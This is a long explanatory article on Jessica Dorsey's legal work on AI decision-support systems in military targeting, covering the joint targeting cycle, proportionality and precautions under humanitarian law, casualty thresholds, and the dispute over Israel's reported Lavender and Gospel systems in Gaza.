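# Jessica Dorsey on algorithmic targeting and AI decision support in warfare

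## Jessica Dorsey's work and the law of targeting

Jessica Dorsey is an international lawyer at Utrecht University in the Netherlands. She studies what happens to soldiers' legal duties when software proposes whom or what to attack and a person approves the proposal. She argues that the person may formally make the decision without having real control over it, even though armies describe such software as an aid that leaves the decision with a human. The law requires the people who plan an attack to check the target and look for ways to spare civilians. Someone who has seconds per target and cannot see how the software reached its result can do neither properly. *The ‘Need’ for Speed*, a 2024 post Dorsey wrote with Marta Bo of the Asser Institute in The Hague, warned that the pace and volume of proposals "may make human judgment impossible or, de facto, meaningless". Dorsey focuses on how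 armies use AI. She does not ask them to give it up altogether, and she accepts that some systems may bring benefits by design.

### Posts and research programme

Utrecht University lists Dorsey as assistant professor of international law and an expert member of the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, an international advisory body. She is also managing editor of Opinio Juris, a blog on international law, and sits on the executive board of Airwars, an organisation that records civilian casualties of war. She has worked on the use of force, especially by drones, for more than fifteen years. Her editorial and board roles are relevant to reading her work, because several of her texts appeared on Opinio Juris and *Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026) uses an Airwars count of nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in the first 40 days of the Iran war.

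Much of her research belongs to the Realities of Algorithmic Warfare programme, which she leads with Lauren Gould, a scholar of conflict studies. According to the university's project record, *Realities of Algorithmic Warfare Programme*, it runs from 1 December 2022 to 1 January 2027. Members include Marijn Hoijtink, who works on military technology and international relations, and the doctoral candidate Linde Arentze. The programme draws on law, conflict studies, and media and cultural studies. Its partners include The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), Airwars, Amnesty International, and research groups in Denmark, Belgium and Britain.

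On an early page for the programme, Utrecht University researchers wrote of opportunities as well as serious risks, and nearly all their questions concerned autonomous weapons. The current page, *Realities of Algorithmic Warfare*, no longer mentions opportunities. It adds Gaza to the list of battlefields and includes civilian harm among the central questions.

The programme's output includes scholarship, journalism and public events. In February 2023 Dorsey, Gould and Hoijtink took part in a session on the programme's theme at an intergovernmental summit on military AI in The Hague, as recorded in HCSS's *REAIM Summit 2023 Tim Sweijs on the Realities of Algorithmic Warfare* (2023). Gould, Arentze and Hoijtink later wrote a magazine investigation for *De Groene Amsterdammer* and *Knack*, presented in Utrecht University's *From Human to Data Point to a Target of Kamikaze Drones*. The investigation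 traced military AI from civilian harm back to the officers and companies behind it. The same three also wrote a paper, "Tracing Algorithmic Harm", which Gould discussed in Intelligence Explosion's podcast episode *The Algorithmic Kill Chain*. Dorsey's contribution is mostly legal.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Her argument depends on distinguishing two kinds of technology. An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Asser Institute's *“AI Is killing autonomously. Time for new rules”* (2026) describes a recent case in which a swarm of ten drones killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut, in Ukraine. People launched the swarm and chose the area, and the software identified the targets. An AWS need not contain AI, since some writers count landmines as AWS.

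An AI decision-support system (AI-DSS) is software that uses AI to analyse data and recommend options, such as targets, to a human who decides. The best-known example in service is the Maven Smart System, a US military platform that runs on technology from the company Palantir. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a study of how people respond to machine advice, the US command in the Middle East reportedly used Maven extensively in the war against Iran. Information that used to take hours or days to reach senior commanders arrived in minutes.

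In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) compared autonomous weapon systems (AWS) with AI decision support systems (AI-DSS). If an AWS misidentifies a target, the error can kill at once, whereas the same error by an AI-DSS causes harm only if a person acts on it. That person is a safeguard if they check the system's output, but Blanchard and Bruun warn that they can become a passive approver, which makes the two kinds of system less different in practice. They also note that an AWS works only at the moment of attack, while an AI-DSS can shape the choices that come before it.

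### The joint targeting cycle

The United States and NATO organise those choices in a procedure called the joint targeting cycle. Its six phases overlap and loop back in practice.

1. *Objectives.* The commander sets out what the campaign should achieve.
2. *Target development and prioritisation.* Analysts identify possible targets, check them against intelligence and rank them.
3. *Capabilities analysis.* Planners compare the available weapons and estimate their effects, including the expected harm to civilians.
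4. *Decision and force assignment.* The commander approves targets and assigns aircraft, artillery or other forces to them.
5. *Mission execution.* Crews carry out the strike.
6. *Assessment.* Analysts work out what the strike did and whether another should follow.

Militaries reportedly use AI mainly in phases 2, 3 and 5. In phase 2, it sifts drone footage, satellite images and intercepted calls and proposes targets. In phase 3, models can help estimate civilian harm and compare ways of striking. In phase 5, software can track a target's location until the attack. Few reports describe AI in phase 4, when the commander decides, but Dorsey worries most about that phase because the commander relies on what the earlier phases produce.

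### The rules an attacker must follow

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, governs how armies fight. Its main text on targeting is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel have not ratified it, but its core targeting rules bind them as customary law, which develops from state practice.

Under the first rule, distinction, attackers may target only combatants, military objectives and civilians who take a direct part in hostilities. Article 51, reproduced in Crimes of War's *Art 51*, protects civilians "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". A building is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Dorsey and Moffett (2026) point out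 in *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* that, in case of doubt, the attacker must presume that a person or object is civilian. Article 51 also prohibits indiscriminate attacks, which include striking without a specific military objective and treating separate objectives across a town as a single target.

Article 57, on precautions in attack, requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to choose weapons and tactics that avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it. "Feasible" means practicable under the circumstances, so an army short of time might say that further checks were not feasible. But Shoker and Dorsey argue that technology can raise the legal standard where it makes extra precautions possible. On that reading, an army with better software must do more checking to protect civilians, and it cannot treat a shortage of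 time as a fixed circumstance if it chose the tempo itself.

The same article opens with a broader duty to take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, including troop movements. *Principle of precautions*, published by CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre, classes this duty as an obligation of conduct, so whether a commander has met it does not depend on whether civilians die. The duty requires more care when the risk to civilians is greater.

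The proportionality rule in Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii) forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit of measurement. Dorsey insists that a commander should reach the proportionality question only after taking all feasible precautions, when some civilian harm still looks unavoidable. A commander who starts with proportionality asks whether the number of deaths is acceptable instead of how to avoid killing those people.

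Courts and military lawyers judge these decisions by what a reasonable military commander would have decided, without hindsight, on the information reasonably available at the time. Two reasonable commanders may differ. Ignorance is only a partial defence, because what a commander should have known also matters, as Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) stress in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*. They also warn that if every army works at machine speed, a hurried check may come to look like what a reasonable commander does, which would loosen the law without anyone amending it. This prediction about how lawyers and courts will behave so far rests more on argument than on decided cases.

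### One house, six phases

A hypothetical case shows where the rules have a practical effect. Suppose an army receives a report that a fighter is sheltering in a two-storey house in a town.

In phase 1, nobody at headquarters knows about the house yet, but the duty of constant care already applies to how the commander frames the campaign. Bo and Dorsey find it hard to see how an army can comply with the law if it aims to generate as many targets as possible rather than to spare civilians as far as it can.

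In phase 2, an AI-DSS links a phone to the fighter and the phone to the address, and ranks the house near the top of a list. The principle of distinction raises the questions of whether the man is a fighter or just bought a second-hand phone, and whether anyone uses the building for military action or it is only a family's home. A single score can hide these two questions. If only the man is a lawful target, the house is civilian property that the strike would destroy. Article 57 obliges the analysts to do what they feasibly can to find out, perhaps by sending a drone for a fresh look or checking how old the address record is. If doubt remains, the presumption of civilian status applies.

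In phase 3 a model estimates that five civilians live there. Under the duty to take precautions, the planners must ask whether a smaller warhead would do or whether they could wait until the man drives off alone. The estimate of five may also be unreliable, because such estimates often leave out secondary explosions, such as from a gas canister in the kitchen, and barely account for what happens to a family that survives but loses its home.

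The commander receives the file in phase 4, when proportionality applies. Five expected deaths may be excessive if the man carries messages but may not be if he directs rocket fire at a city, so the commander cannot decide from the number alone. But software has already picked the house and supplied the number, and the commander may not see its reasons or the candidates it ranked lower. A reasonable commander would ask how old the address record is. Dorsey's argument depends on whether the commander has time to ask and staff who can answer.

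The duty to check continues after a strike is approved. Article 57(2)(b) requires whoever controls the strike to cancel or suspend it if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive, as it might if the crew in phase 5 sees the man leave or a group of children arrive. The article also calls for an effective advance warning to civilians unless circumstances do not permit one, and an attacker hunting one man would probably claim that exception.

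In phase 6, analysts establish how many people died and compare the total with the estimate. Dorsey treats this comparison as part of the law of precautions. An army that never learns that its estimates are too low will repeat the error in later strikes.

A small team could do all this for one house in an afternoon. According to Shoker and Dorsey, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. That total shows how much checking the law would have required, but not how many analysts worked on each target or for how long, so it cannot prove that they skipped the checks.

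### Main texts, 2024 to 2026

- April 2024: Bo and Dorsey, *The ‘Need’ for Speed*, on what fast target production costs civilians.
- May 2025: HCSS's *Proportionality under Pressure*, a policy note by Dorsey on AI-DSS in the joint targeting cycle.
- June 2025: Dorsey and Bo, *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, a 45-page legal study of the reported Israeli systems; the preprint bears the label volume 106 of *International Law Studies*, but the journal's contents page, *Artificial Intelligence, War, and International Law* (2026), places the article in volume 107.
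- November 2025: Assaad and Dorsey, *Designing Lawful Military AI*, on technical and legal design, with Zena Assaad.
- January 2026: Dorsey, *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting*, in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, on the habit of turning proportionality into arithmetic.
- May 2026: Dorsey and Moffett, *Warification and the Illusion of Precision*, on how AI widens the range of what armies treat as targetable, drawn from a longer article with Luke Moffett in the *Yearbook of International Humanitarian Law*.
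- July 2026: Woodcock and Dorsey, *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, on outdated intelligence and the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, with Taylor Kate Woodcock.
- August 2026: Shoker and Dorsey, *Testing the Limits*, on the lack of tests for language models in targeting, with Sarah Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team.

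## From drone strikes to AI: her case against deciding by numbers

Armies turned legal judgement into numbers long before they had AI. Dorsey traces the habit to the Vietnam War in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?* (2026), her article for the *International Review of the Red Cross*. She uses the term "quantification logics" for translating a legal or ethical question into a score, a threshold or a statistical model, and then treating the output as the answer. In her view, AI produces these numbers faster and brings them into more decisions. She worries most about proportionality, which no formula can settle.

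### From Vietnam to the drone campaigns

In Vietnam the US military measured its progress in pacifying the countryside with the Hamlet Evaluation System, which rated hamlets on factors such as enemy presence and government control. Some of the inputs were subjective and people manipulated others, so the ratings did not accurately reflect conditions in the hamlets. Critics later used the term "McNamara fallacy", after US defence secretary Robert McNamara, for the mistake of assuming that whatever nobody can measure does not matter. In the same era the military began to estimate "collateral damage" before an attack. The estimates first covered infrastructure and only later civilian deaths.

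Network-centric warfare, a late twentieth-century doctrine, linked sensors, commanders and weapons so that forces could share information and act sooner. Dorsey sees this as the point where speed became a mark of good decision-making.

The drone campaigns after 2001 combined counting with speed. Planners used imagery and other data in the Collateral Damage Estimation Tool, better known as "Bugsplat", to predict civilian harm. They used a reference table to estimate how many people were likely to be in a target area. The results looked more exact than they were. Marc Garlasco, who worked on US targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, told the trade newspaper Defense Daily that planners had relied on historical census figures, which biased the models.

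Drone operators also carried out "signature strikes". *Military drones in Europe* (Dorsey and Amaral, 2021) describes these as attacks on people whose identities the attacker does not know, but whose movements, location and affiliations suggest involvement in terrorism. Here the statistics concern distinction, or who is a lawful target. A system that ranks people by how closely their behaviour matches a fighter's does much the same thing with more data.

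### What she took from the drone debate

Two concerns from Dorsey's work on drones carried over to her writing on AI. One is transparency. She and Nilza Amaral, of the London think tank Chatham House, argued that outsiders cannot hold a government to account for strikes it will not describe, although disclosure does not guarantee accountability. They pointed to Britain's defence ministry, which reported one civilian death from air strikes that killed or injured 4,315 Islamic State fighters between 2014 and 2019. They also criticised the Trump administration for ending, in March 2019, a requirement to report civilian casualties from strikes outside areas of active hostilities.

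Dorsey is also concerned about precedent. After the United States killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani with a drone in Iraq in January 2020, she and Amaral warned that other states could copy the practice of killing foreign officers outside a recognised war. In E-International Relations' *Interview* (2021), Dorsey extended the warning to automation. She doubted that taking humans out of the loop would go well, because states had not agreed on a legal framework even for drones that humans fully controlled.

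She proposed modest, mostly European solutions. She wanted states to publish their legal guidelines and rules of engagement for drones, and parliaments to set up oversight bodies. In 2017 she drafted a common EU position for the European Parliament. According to the Nuhanovic Foundation's *Towards an EU common position on the use of armed drones*, some members supported common principles, while others replied that the EU already had a position and urgently needed export rules instead.

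In *Transparency, Accountability and Legitimacy*, Dorsey and Amaral (2021) argued that drone policy cannot be separated from drone technology, because a government can only choose certain policies once it has the technology for them. They were answering the common objection that the problem is the policy and the machine is incidental. Dorsey now reasons the same way about AI: an army cannot adopt a policy of striking hundreds of targets a day unless it has technology that can supply that many.

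### Nineteen deaths under a limit of twenty

Her main example of quantification is the non-combatant casualty cut-off value (NCV), the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs higher-level approval. Dorsey dates its introduction to 2011, but the practice is older than the name, since US forces already had a limit of 30 for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. During much of the Obama administration, the value for most targets was zero. The Pentagon dropped the NCV from doctrine in 2018.

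Dorsey objects to setting a permitted number of deaths because it encourages commanders to start with proportionality, which should be the last safeguard. In her account of the law, they should consider precautions first and keep taking them throughout, since new information can always open up a safer option.

Suppose planners want to kill a militia leader who is staying in an apartment block. Their model predicts 19 civilian deaths and the NCV is 20, so the local commander can approve the strike without asking a superior. But the drone crew has noticed that the man drives to a depot every evening. If the army could hit his car six hours later, with almost nobody nearby and without losing any military advantage, then waiting is a feasible precaution and the law requires it. A commander who strikes the building anyway has broken the law, even if 19 deaths would not have been excessive.

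Even if the man were about to disappear and waiting were impossible, the strike might still be unlawful, because 19 deaths may be excessive for killing someone who commands a few guards at a checkpoint. If the estimate were 21 deaths and the target were more important, a senior officer might lawfully approve the attack. The NCV only determines who has to review a strike, so it doesn't settle whether the strike is lawful.

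Dorsey thinks it does more than that in practice, through anchoring, the tendency of a first number to pull later judgements towards it. Suppose the crew sees two more families enter the block. A fresh estimate might be 30, but a commander who already has 19 in mind may settle on 22. The limit of 20 can act as an anchor too. Because 19 is under the limit, the planners may stop looking for a smaller bomb or a better moment. In *Assessing Israel’s Approach to Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities in Gaza*, Lattimer (2023) described the same concern about NCVs, that an upper limit on deaths can obscure the duty to avoid or minimise them.

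Dorsey's claim about targeting is an inference from how people behave in other settings. Anchoring is well known in psychology, and it would be odd if commanders were immune to it, but she does not identify a strike in which the number demonstrably changed the decision.

### What the thresholds were for

Geoffrey Corn, a law professor at Texas Tech University and formerly the US Army's senior law-of-war adviser, thinks critics misunderstand casualty thresholds. He and the retired general Charles Wald make this argument in *Correcting the Record on the IDF and Lethal Targeting*, a defence of Israel's conduct in Gaza published in The Cipher Brief. They argue that a threshold limits what a junior commander may decide alone. As the risk to civilians rises, the decision moves to someone with more experience and a wider view. The threshold doesn't determine whether a strike is lawful, so the commander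 must assess proportionality in every case.

Corn is right about the law, and Dorsey now accepts his point. She was less careful in her 2025 policy note for HCSS, where she wrote that a strike below the NCV might go ahead without higher approval "or steps to ensure the legality of the strike". Corn and Wald describe the procedure differently. In the Red Cross article, she credits Corn with explaining that NCVs were never meant to define legality, and she uses a chart from a textbook he co-wrote to show that proportionality comes after precautions. They still disagree about whether a number meant only to determine when a strike needs higher approval also changes what people think is acceptable.

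The best evidence on her side comes from Peter Gersten, a retired US Air Force colonel who disliked NCVs for the opposite reason. He told Defense Daily how the limits began. On 7 October 2001 a Predator drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar in Kandahar. Wald, the general who later wrote with Corn, wanted to strike, but a military lawyer stopped him because the four people around Omar might have been civilians. Omar drove away. Some months later US Central Command held a conference to fix limits in advance, and Gersten said the aim was a "quantifiable number that the lawyers could be told to stand down on". If he is right, the thresholds began as a way to cut legal argument short, which is close to the opposite of what Corn says they are for.

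Gersten also cast doubt on the higher review. When he asked for permission to exceed a limit in the war against Islamic State, his superiors agreed "100 times out of 100". But this is one man's recollection, and he thought commanders should have been free to decide without the limit. He may also have sent up only requests he expected them to approve.

Numbers can also restrain commanders. Chris Woods, then director of Airwars, on whose board Dorsey sits, defended NCVs in the same article. He said that civilian harm fell when the limit was 1 or 5, and that air forces far from the people they bomb need some check. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch said the limit at least forced a conversation about civilian deaths. Neither gave figures, but criticism from David Deptula, a retired general who opposed the zero limit, suggests that the limit made a difference. He said it went far beyond the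 law and gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities.

Anchoring can explain all of this. If a limit of 20 leads people to accept more civilian deaths, a limit of zero should lead them to accept fewer. So Dorsey's argument works well against high thresholds but much less well against thresholds in general. An army that abolishes its NCV without replacing it may end up less restrained.

### What AI adds, and what it cannot do

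The habit is old, but Dorsey sees particular reason for alarm in AI. Drawing on the legal scholars Markus Gunneflo and Gregor Noll, she argues that earlier technologies changed what commanders could do but left the legal reasoning to them, whereas decision support becomes part of that reasoning. An AI-DSS can estimate how many people a strike would kill, rank the target and recommend the weapon before the commander has formed a view. Dorsey compares the commander's position to looking at the world through a straw.

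She also fears that the level of harm commanders accept will keep rising, because targeting is a cycle and the harm accepted today can feed into the models and expectations behind tomorrow's strike. Past data may also be a poor guide. Garlasco said that the US military did not check its predicted deaths against actual deaths, and a model trained on uncorrected records would learn their errors.

AI can also help planners notice civilians they would have missed, and Dorsey concedes that these systems may sometimes help prevent violations. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a Palantir tool that searches a chosen radius around a target for schools, hospitals and homes. Other AI tools can scan news reports, photographs and aid workers' documents for signs of civilians. This looks more like an extra precaution than a licence to kill a set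 number of people. But the user chooses the radius and most of the data, so a narrow search can find no civilian sites even when some are nearby. The magazine saw a company demonstration, which does not show that the tool has reduced deaths.

Dorsey overreaches when she writes in the Red Cross article that algorithmic systems "will always lack the flexibility" for the qualitative side of military decisions. In the 2025 note she writes, more mildly, that they "will not have the flexibility", because "deterministic data processing" leaves no room for uncertainty, deception or incomplete intelligence. That reason is mistaken. Modern AI systems work with probabilities, as she says elsewhere in the note, and an estimate that a man has a 60 per cent chance of being a fighter expresses uncertainty.

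The claim is also outdated, especially the word "always." The leading language models of late 2026 can compare conflicting reports, point out missing information, argue a legal question from several sides and change their conclusion when the facts change. If the address record in a file is three years old, such a model may well point out the problem before a tired officer does.

That does not show that a model can be trusted with a strike. A model cannot account for a family that moved in yesterday if no report mentions them, and an enemy can plant false signals to mislead it. Skill at discussing proportionality also does not show how often a model would be wrong in a real campaign, and Dorsey and Sarah Shoker have complained that suitable tests are lacking. Dorsey's argument that the law gives the decision to people, who remain responsible for it, is better than "always" because it would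 hold even if the models became excellent. Better models could even make anchoring worse, since a commander would have less reason to question a number that is usually right.

### Warification

Thresholds and estimates concern how much harm an army accepts once it has a target. Dorsey and Luke Moffett, a law professor at Queen's University Belfast, have also argued that AI changes what counts as a target. In their post for the Lieber Institute, they call this process "warification" and define it as the way activities, spaces and technologies not traditionally associated with armed conflict become accepted parts of it. It differs from "lawfare", the use of law as a tool of strategy, because the parties to a conflict stretch the meaning of the law itself.

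AI contributes by finding patterns. A car that moves unusually, or a building that civilians share with suspected militants, can turn up on a list because software has linked it to something else. Dorsey and Moffett write that the result is "not necessarily more accurate targeting, but more targets".

This matters even if the software is good. Suppose an army attacks 100 targets, 10 of them by mistake. It then buys software that halves the error rate and lets it attack 1,000 targets. Each strike is now more likely to be right, but the army hits 50 wrong targets instead of 10. A general might answer that the 950 correct strikes could end the war sooner and save lives overall, and nobody could rule that out from these figures alone.

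Dorsey and Moffett have less evidence that AI has widened the categories of lawful target. They cite US Central Command's claim that it was generating 1,000 targets an hour. That figure indicates high volume, but it doesn't show whether military lawyers would have rejected those targets ten years earlier. Signature strikes had already stretched the categories without today's AI.

Their point about precision is stronger. A weapon is precise if it hits what the operator aimed at, even if the operator aimed at the wrong people. Dorsey had made this argument with Amaral in 2021, using a case from Uruzgan province in Afghanistan. In February 2010 a Predator crew mistook civilian travellers for insurgents and called in two helicopters, which killed between 16 and 23 of them. Better aim would not have saved them, because the crew had misidentified them. Precision still has some value in such cases,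 because an accurate weapon spares people nearby.

Choosing the right target is not enough either. In March 2017 a US aircraft bombed two snipers on the second floor of a building in Mosul, Iraq. The bomb killed the snipers and set off explosives that Islamic State had planted, and more than 100 civilians died. The general who approved the strike did not know civilians were inside. According to the investigating officer, the general would have refused had he known.

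### Checking, comparing and slowing down

Dorsey's most practical remedy addresses failures like the one in Mosul. She wants armies to record the same kinds of harm before and after a strike, so that the phase 6 comparison of predicted and actual harm is useful, and to correct the method when it consistently overestimates or underestimates harm. The record should cover injury, displacement and lost livelihoods as well as deaths, and draw on reports from affected communities and aid groups.

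The Pentagon has resisted part of this. A spokesman told Defense Daily that it was generally not practical to isolate how well a single estimation tool reduces casualties, because so many other things affect the outcome. Larry Lewis, who co-wrote a 2010 study of civilian casualties for the US Joint Staff, replied that it was both practical and necessary, given the gaps he had seen between predicted and actual harm. Lewis has the stronger argument. An army that cannot say how far off its estimates usually are should not treat an estimate of 19 as safely below 20. The remedy is also a form of quantification, which shows that Dorsey accepts counting the dead but objects to letting numbers decide.

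She would also change how commanders learn proportionality. Trainees would compare a proposed strike with past ones, looking at what the planners expected and what happened, instead of working to a threshold. Lawyers reason from precedent in much the same way. This training depends on armies investigating the outcomes of their strikes, which they have often not done, and they keep many of the relevant records secret.

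Her last proposal is to build pauses into the software and the procedure so that a person must question the recommendation, with more time for riskier decisions. Houston Cantwell, a retired US general, gave Air & Space Forces Magazine an example of what a pause can achieve. In 2010 he was flying over an Afghan town when an American convoy came under fire from several buildings. The rules allowed him to bomb the buildings, but he and his wingman held back because the fire was doing little damage and civilians lived nearby. A gunship destroyed the firing positions 15 minutes later.

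Mullah Omar's escape shows that waiting can let a target drive away. Deptula adds that in a war with China the United States might face thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day, and he would not use such civilian-harm tools against an invasion fleet. That is reasonable for ships at sea but much less so for a port city. Dorsey's idea of matching the delay to the risk can work for both, but she does not say how long a pause should last or who may waive it when the commander wants to move faster.

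## Whether human review means anything at speed: the dispute over Gaza

Pausing to review a target helps only if the reviewer can learn something and act on it. Dorsey doubts that officers can do this, mainly because of the Gaza war, which began after Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023. Israeli intelligence officers have described approving targets in seconds, but the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny that their procedures allow it. Outsiders have not examined the software or the army's records, so much of the dispute is about how far to trust a few anonymous officers.

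### What the systems reportedly do

The fullest account is by Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. Yuval Abraham spoke to six intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets during the war. Their accounts cover three systems:

- The Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other structures from which militants may operate.
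- Lavender proposes people. It gives almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Officers choose the score above which someone becomes a potential target.
- "Where's Daddy?" tracks people already on the list and alerts an officer when one of them enters the family home.

People other than the officers who spoke to Abraham have also described the scoring. According to The Jerusalem Post, three people familiar with the systems told the Washington Post that Lavender rated individuals, and that sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phone numbers could raise the score. Abraham also obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli military AI centre described ranking people by their similarity to known militants and setting a threshold. In its reply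 to the Guardian, the IDF denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist", which is hard to reconcile with the lecture.

The claims about what officers did with the scores have less support. In +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, a podcast interview, Abraham said he wants at least three sources for a claim that rests on testimony alone. Several of the officers he interviewed said the only check on junior suspects was whether the target was a man. The famous figure of 20 seconds comes from one of them, a senior officer he calls B.

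### How speed could empty the review

Bo and Dorsey published their post on Opinio Juris the day after Abraham's article. They developed the case in *International Law Studies*, arguing that AI decision support systems can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. They describe several pressures on the person reviewing a target, each of which makes it harder to take the precautions the law requires.

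Lack of time most directly affects the duty to verify. Bo and Dorsey quote an Israeli source who said there was "no time to delve deep into the target". Another said that forces sometimes shelled a wide area around a phone signal to avoid the extra work of locating it more precisely. The second case is the clearer legal problem, because the more careful option would have taken only a little more work. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) also rejects lack of time as an excuse when the army itself chose the tempo.

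Volume matters because of action bias, the tendency to act even when holding back would turn out better. According to Utrecht University, the former Israeli chief of staff Aviv Kohavi said that the army used to identify 50 targets a year and could now identify at least 100 a day. That would be at least 36,500 over a full year, but the rate may not be steady. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Battlefield*, Mimran and Dahan (2024) put the Gospel's output at 200 targets for the whole 11-day Gaza operation in 2021.

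Bo and Dorsey fear that a long queue of targets makes strikes more likely, when the better precaution might be to wait until a family has left. But one officer told Abraham that if a strike fell through, "you immediately move on to the next target", which suggests that a long list could also make a strike easier to give up. In these accounts, the pressure came mostly from superiors. B. said that they shouted for more targets, and that the army lowered its threshold for attack when too few people scored high enough.

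Even an analyst with enough time may approve a bad target because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, even against contrary evidence. Two months into the war, Dorsey said on Al Jazeera that the reporting showed several warning signs of it. But the officers Abraham interviewed said the army told them to treat Lavender's output almost as an order, with no duty to look at the raw intelligence. Someone who skips the check because of such an instruction isn't necessarily biased. This weakens the psychological part of Dorsey's case but strengthens the legal part, because a policy of not checking is much easier to judge against the duty to verify than a mental habit is.

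Finally, Bo and Dorsey object that the army accepted a known error rate, reportedly about 10 per cent. The duty to verify applies to each target, so a low overall error rate does not excuse an army from checking a particular man when a check is feasible. But human analysts also make mistakes, and no army could attack anyone if a known error rate were unlawful in itself. The rate counts against the army only if feasible checks would have lowered it. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man. Confirming who was using the phone might have caught those mistakes, which listening for a male voice could not.

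### Twenty seconds and ten per cent

Lavender's list reportedly peaked at 37,000 names. Reviewing each name for 20 seconds would take about 206 hours in total, which ten analysts could finish in three working days. Reviewing each for half an hour would take 18,500 hours, or just under three weeks for 100 analysts working ten hours a day. With enough staff, even a much fuller review of the whole list would have taken only weeks, so the haste seems to have been a choice.

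The calculation does not show that the army spent only 206 hours on review. B.'s figure covers a single step, and he said that permission to bomb still depended on an examination of collateral damage. The list peaked at 37,000 names, but its size changed with the threshold, and being on it did not always lead to a strike.

An error rate of 10 per cent across the list would mean 3,700 people were wrongly marked. Bo and Dorsey make a similar inference, that one in ten "individuals or objects will not be legitimate military targets", but they are too confident. The reported figure was for Lavender, which marks people, not objects, and it does not establish how many of those people were civilians.

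According to Abraham's sources, the figure came from a manual check about two weeks into the war, when intelligence staff examined a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected. If they checked 300, sampling error alone would give a range of roughly 2,400 to 5,000 mistakes on the full list. The threshold is a bigger problem, because someone who barely makes the list is presumably more likely to be a civilian than someone near the top. A sample drawn at a high threshold would therefore be a poor guide to a longer list drawn at a lower one.

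The error rate also depends on what the staff counted as an error. They reportedly checked whether each person was affiliated with Hamas, which ran Gaza's government and employed police as well as fighters. One source said the data used to train Lavender included civil defence workers. If the staff used an equally loose definition, they would have counted a civil defence worker as a correct result, and more than 10 per cent of the list would have been unlawful targets.

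The number of people attacked by mistake could be well above or well below 3,700. Analysts or commanders may have rejected some wrongly listed names before an attack, which would lower the number. Other mistakes arise only after the list exists, for instance when tracking software links the right man to the wrong house, and these would add to it.

### The Israeli reply

The IDF (2024) gave its fullest answer in *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, last updated in October 2026. It describes Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence, and the Gospel as a tool that suggests which objects an analyst should research. Neither tool may be the sole basis for a target. The analyst must independently examine the basis for a suggestion, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target. An operational commander then assesses the proportionality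 of that attack and decides whether to strike. On this account, the 20-second review would be harmless as one of many checks but would break the rules if it were the only one.

Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, two Israeli researchers, respond directly to Bo and Dorsey. They say Lavender is used in the intelligence-gathering phase, and that a suggested target then goes to a "target room", where legal advisers, operational advisers, engineers and more senior intelligence officers review it and sometimes reject it. They call the reported 20-second check alarming if accurate, and they accept that automation bias is hard to avoid in intense fighting. As a remedy, they insist that the target room be used "always" and "without exceptions".

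Two other analysts also place the tools early in a longer process, but neither defends how the army used them. In *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, Noah Sylvia describes the many later points at which a person could stop a bad strike, but he concludes that the IDF used AI to expand and speed up targeting, not to refine it. Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, argues that the IDF describes how the tools should work, while the officers describe how people used them under pressure.

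Christopher Elliott, a war crimes researcher, finds it implausible that targets were carefully reviewed at the pace Israel reported. The Israeli air force announced that it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. Elliott guesses that about ten military lawyers were on duty for targeting at any one time. If they split the work evenly, each would have had about 17 minutes per target. That might be enough for a rocket-launching site that analysts had vetted before the war, but it is very little time for a family home.

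The best defence came from Brian Cox, a former US military lawyer, in the comments below Elliott's post. Cox wrote that the law does not require a lawyer to review every target, since commanders receive legal training and can apply it themselves. He also objected to accusing an army of widespread crimes on the word of unnamed sources whose reliability outsiders cannot assess. Both points are fair. But Cox added that he had reviewed thousands of target files and had several times prevented a strike that would have killed civilians. His experience is good evidence that a careful second look saves civilians who would die without it.

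Elliott replied that Israel had no troops inside Gaza on 8 October who needed immediate air support, so most of the early targets could have waited for a fuller check. He conceded that active rocket launchers were an exception. His argument seems right, and it matters legally because a fuller check is more feasible when the target is a house, which can be struck later.

B. defended Lavender on different grounds, saying he trusted a statistical system more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". The realistic alternative may have been an angry and exhausted analyst, and nobody has published an error rate for analysts working without Lavender. His argument supports using the scores as one input, but gives no reason why a calmer colleague could not have checked them.

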